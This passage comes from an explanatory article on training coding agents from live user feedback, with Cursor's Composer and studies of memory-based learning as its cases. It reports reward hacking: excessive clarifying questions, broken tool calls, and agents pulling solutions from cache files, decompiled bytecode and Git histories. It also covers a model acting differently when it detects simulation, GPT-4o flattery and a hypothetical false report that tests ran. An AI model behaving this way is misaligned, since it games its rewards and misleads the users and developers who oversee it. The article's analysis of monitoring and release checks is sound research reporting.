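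The other hack was subtler. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

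A simplified reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with probability $p$ of being kept earns $2p-1$ on average, so a question is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 50%. If each question costs 0.4, asking is worthwhile only when

$$2p-1<-0.4,\quad\text{or}\quad p<30\%.$$

The right penalty for asking a clarifying question depends on how much the question annoys the user and how much the answer improves the edit. Developers can't assume that every feedback signal overvalues these questions, because predicted thumbs-up ratings at Meta undervalued them.

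### Do real users expose hacks sooner?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that turns behaviour into rewards, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to each hack.

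This is plausible for failures that interrupt people's work. A user whose agent keeps making broken tool calls will probably complain, and the complaint is evidence independent of the reward the model exploited. But Jackson and colleagues found the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, and they don't say how they discovered the broken calls.

Monitoring also works in simulators. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the company deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered both with agentic monitoring tools. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, adds that agents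 searched projects' Git histories and the internet for finished solutions. Cursor now removes the history and restricts which websites an agent can reach during benchmark tests.

The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's hacks arose because it didn't. Users expose only the hacks they notice and dislike. People in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the simulated travellers in the booking experiment couldn't see that their bookings had failed. If a coding agent falsely reports that it has run the tests, the user may not find out for weeks. A developer using a simulator can check immediately whether the tests ran, without giving the faulty model to anyone.

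### Training in the software that people use

Live training has the advantage of a real environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and that it behaves differently there than in the product.

The harness also affects how well a model works. Heule and Katz give the example of editing files. OpenAI trains its models to write a patch, which lists the changes to a file, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Either company's models can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes. A developer who adds a tool to the product should therefore add it to the training environment as well. When Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, realised that its agent had no efficient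 way to look up definitions in code, it added tools for this to both the product and the training environment, then retrained the model.

In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the common shortcut of writing a small, simple harness just for training. Such a harness is easy to control, but the model never learns to deal with what the real one does, such as shortening a long conversation or inserting saved memories.

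The other shortcut is to record the real product's traffic and reconstruct the training data from it. The reconstruction can be wrong because the same text can be divided into different tokens. If the model wrote "header" as "head" and "er" but the reconstruction treats it as one token, training uses the probability of a choice the model never made. A production agent also calls the model for background jobs, such as writing summaries, and these calls can look like part of its work for the user in the log.

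Li, Liu and colleagues instead run the production agent itself during training. The training system answers every request from the agent and records the exact tokens and their probabilities. A special mode turns off the background jobs, and the system rejects any request whose origin it can't identify.

The reasons for this design are convincing, but the experiment doesn't measure its benefit, because the baseline models used the same harness and differed in their training algorithm. Two models solved 37 and 44 of 100 test tasks, while their baselines solved 34 and 41. The special mode also turns off memory and the automatic shortening of conversations, so it doesn't fully match the product.

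### Checks before and after release

Before each release, regression tests compare the new checkpoint with earlier results. Cursor tested Composer 2 on a fixed copy of its production servers and editor, so that a change in the surrounding software couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model. Besides coding tasks, the tests covered whether the model leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question, and how it handles ambiguous requests and interruptions. Developers need to test for both too much and too little of a behavior, because a fix for excessive editing can produce a model that hardly edits at all.

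Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If the release test allows each checkpoint to score up to 0.2 points below the previous one, 24 releases in five days could lower the score by 4.8 points without any checkpoint failing. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would prevent this.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the developer extends it to more people if nothing goes wrong. But randomly assigning individuals to versions doesn't work for every product. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers. All passengers draw on the same drivers, so the old and new systems would have interfered with each other if they had run at the same time. Before the global release, Lyft therefore ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate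 between the two systems over time. Programmers who share a codebase also affect one another, so a coding company may do better to assign whole teams to a version.

After release, Heule and Katz use automatic alerts that trigger when any tool's rate of unexplained errors exceeds a fixed limit. For ordinary errors, such as a model trying to read a file that doesn't exist, the alert is based on the usual rate for that tool and model. Alerts like these could have revealed a model that had begun breaking its tool calls on purpose. Once a week, an agent also searches the logs for new problems and files reports.

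If a problem reaches users, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. Rapid retraining makes this harder. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a fault that takes three days to notice may already be in 14 checkpoints. The developer has to find the last checkpoint without the fault, and most of the data collected since then will be off-policy for it. Jackson and colleagues describe tests before each release of Composer but no staged release or rule for rolling back. The short interval also leaves little time for people to try each checkpoint, so a developer who relies on automatic tests for each release would still need a slower human review of the accumulated changes.

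### One model, many models or a memory

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may follow unusual conventions. Live training suits this because the model learns from the people who will use it. The difficulty is getting enough data. Suppose a useful update needs reactions to 100,000 edits, and a company's programmers produce 2,000 a day. Collecting them would take 50 days. Each organisation's model would also need its own release tests.

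Another option is to leave the weights fixed and store lessons as text that the agent looks up when needed. A lesson takes effect immediately, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents learn when they receive only one verdict per completed task.

In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested a memory system made by the company they work for. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks, four times each, with a language model playing the customer. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agents with memory saved a rule about what to do in a given situation. One version was told only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the full correct sequence of actions after a failure.

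The open model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% with the one-bit verdict, and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral Large did better with the rules that Claude had saved than with its own, succeeding in 28.9% of conversations.

These gains came from repeating the same tasks. On its first attempt at each task, Mistral Large did about as well with memory as without it, even though by the later tasks the memory contained many lessons from other tasks. The study therefore supports using memory for recurring problems, such as applying a bank's rule for replacing a card, but provides no evidence that the lessons help with new ones. The verdicts in the study were also always correct, whereas real users sometimes make mistakes.

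*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with weight updates. A small open model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, worked through 1,800 research tasks or 2,000 office tasks, attempting each once. After each attempt, a simulated user gave a score and a comment.

Self-rewarded exploration (SRE) is designed for live tasks, where the agent gets only one attempt. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. Later, when the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies. The original model, without this training, reads the user's feedback on the live attempt, writes criteria based on it and scores the new attempts. Training then compares the seven attempts with one another, as in GRPO.

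The model makes errors when it scores its own work, but Tan and colleagues prove that extra attempts can still help. If the best of seven attempts is on average 0.20 better than a single attempt, and no score is off by more than 0.05, choosing the attempt with the highest score loses at most 0.10, so at least half of the advantage remains. An error that raises all seven scores equally doesn't change which attempt is chosen.

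The table shows the average gain over the untrained model during the stream of tasks, and the final score on 200 new tasks of each type.

| Method | What changes | Research, gain during use | Research, new tasks | Office work, gain during use | Office work, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 21.3 | – | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Written instructions | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
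| CASCADE | Stored examples | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, from the live attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | Weights, from seven extra attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Changing the weights worked much better than memory on research tasks. On office work, stored examples did slightly better than training on the live attempt alone, and SRE beat stored examples by only 1.2 points on new tasks. In a shorter test, SRE still beat the untrained model when 80% of the feedback was misleading, partly because the scoring criteria drew on the task and the agent's work as well as the feedback. But the simulated users judged work against hidden lists of requirements, and real users rarely have such clear standards.

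The studies don't show whether memory or training is better in general, because they tested different models on different kinds of task. Tan and colleagues found that small models often failed to read their stored instructions or to carry them out, so memory might work better with a larger model. The results suggest that rules like a bank's are better kept in memory, because they apply to recurring situations and may need to change at short notice. They also suggest training the model's weights on skills such as checking a spreadsheet before submitting it, since the agent needs these in tasks it has never seen. A shared model can learn such skills from everyone who allows it, while each organisation keeps its own memory.

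### When a task takes hours

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and return to the user less often. Feedback will then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer because the user will judge a complete result. Agents will also be less able to avoid negative feedback by asking a question, since a user who returns after five hours to find only a question has good reason to be annoyed.

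Training becomes harder as tasks get longer. An agent that takes five hours per task instead of five minutes returns a sixtieth as many verdicts in the same time. Wei and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the noise scale can grow in proportion to a task's length. In the worst case, each update would then need 60 times as many verdicts, and the same number of agents would take 3,600 times as long to return them. Running more agents at once would shorten the wait.

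Old data also becomes a bigger problem as sessions get longer. Raising the probability of each token by only 0.001% makes a 200,000-token session about 7.4 times as likely, roughly the same effect as a 1% increase over 200 tokens. A long task may also still be running when the next checkpoint appears. If the agent stays on the old version, its data is out of date when it finishes. If it switches, the final verdict applies to the work of two versions. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor switches versions in the middle of an attempt so that the later tokens come from a newer version.

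It is also hard to tell from a single verdict which of several hundred steps went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at particular points in its simulated sessions. For example, if the model had called a tool that didn't exist, the system inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake. It then applied self-distillation, as in the methods for users' complaints, but only to that step. This method depends on finding the right step first. When a user returns after five hours and writes "it dropped the header", the mistake may be in one line that the agent wrote in the first ten minutes.
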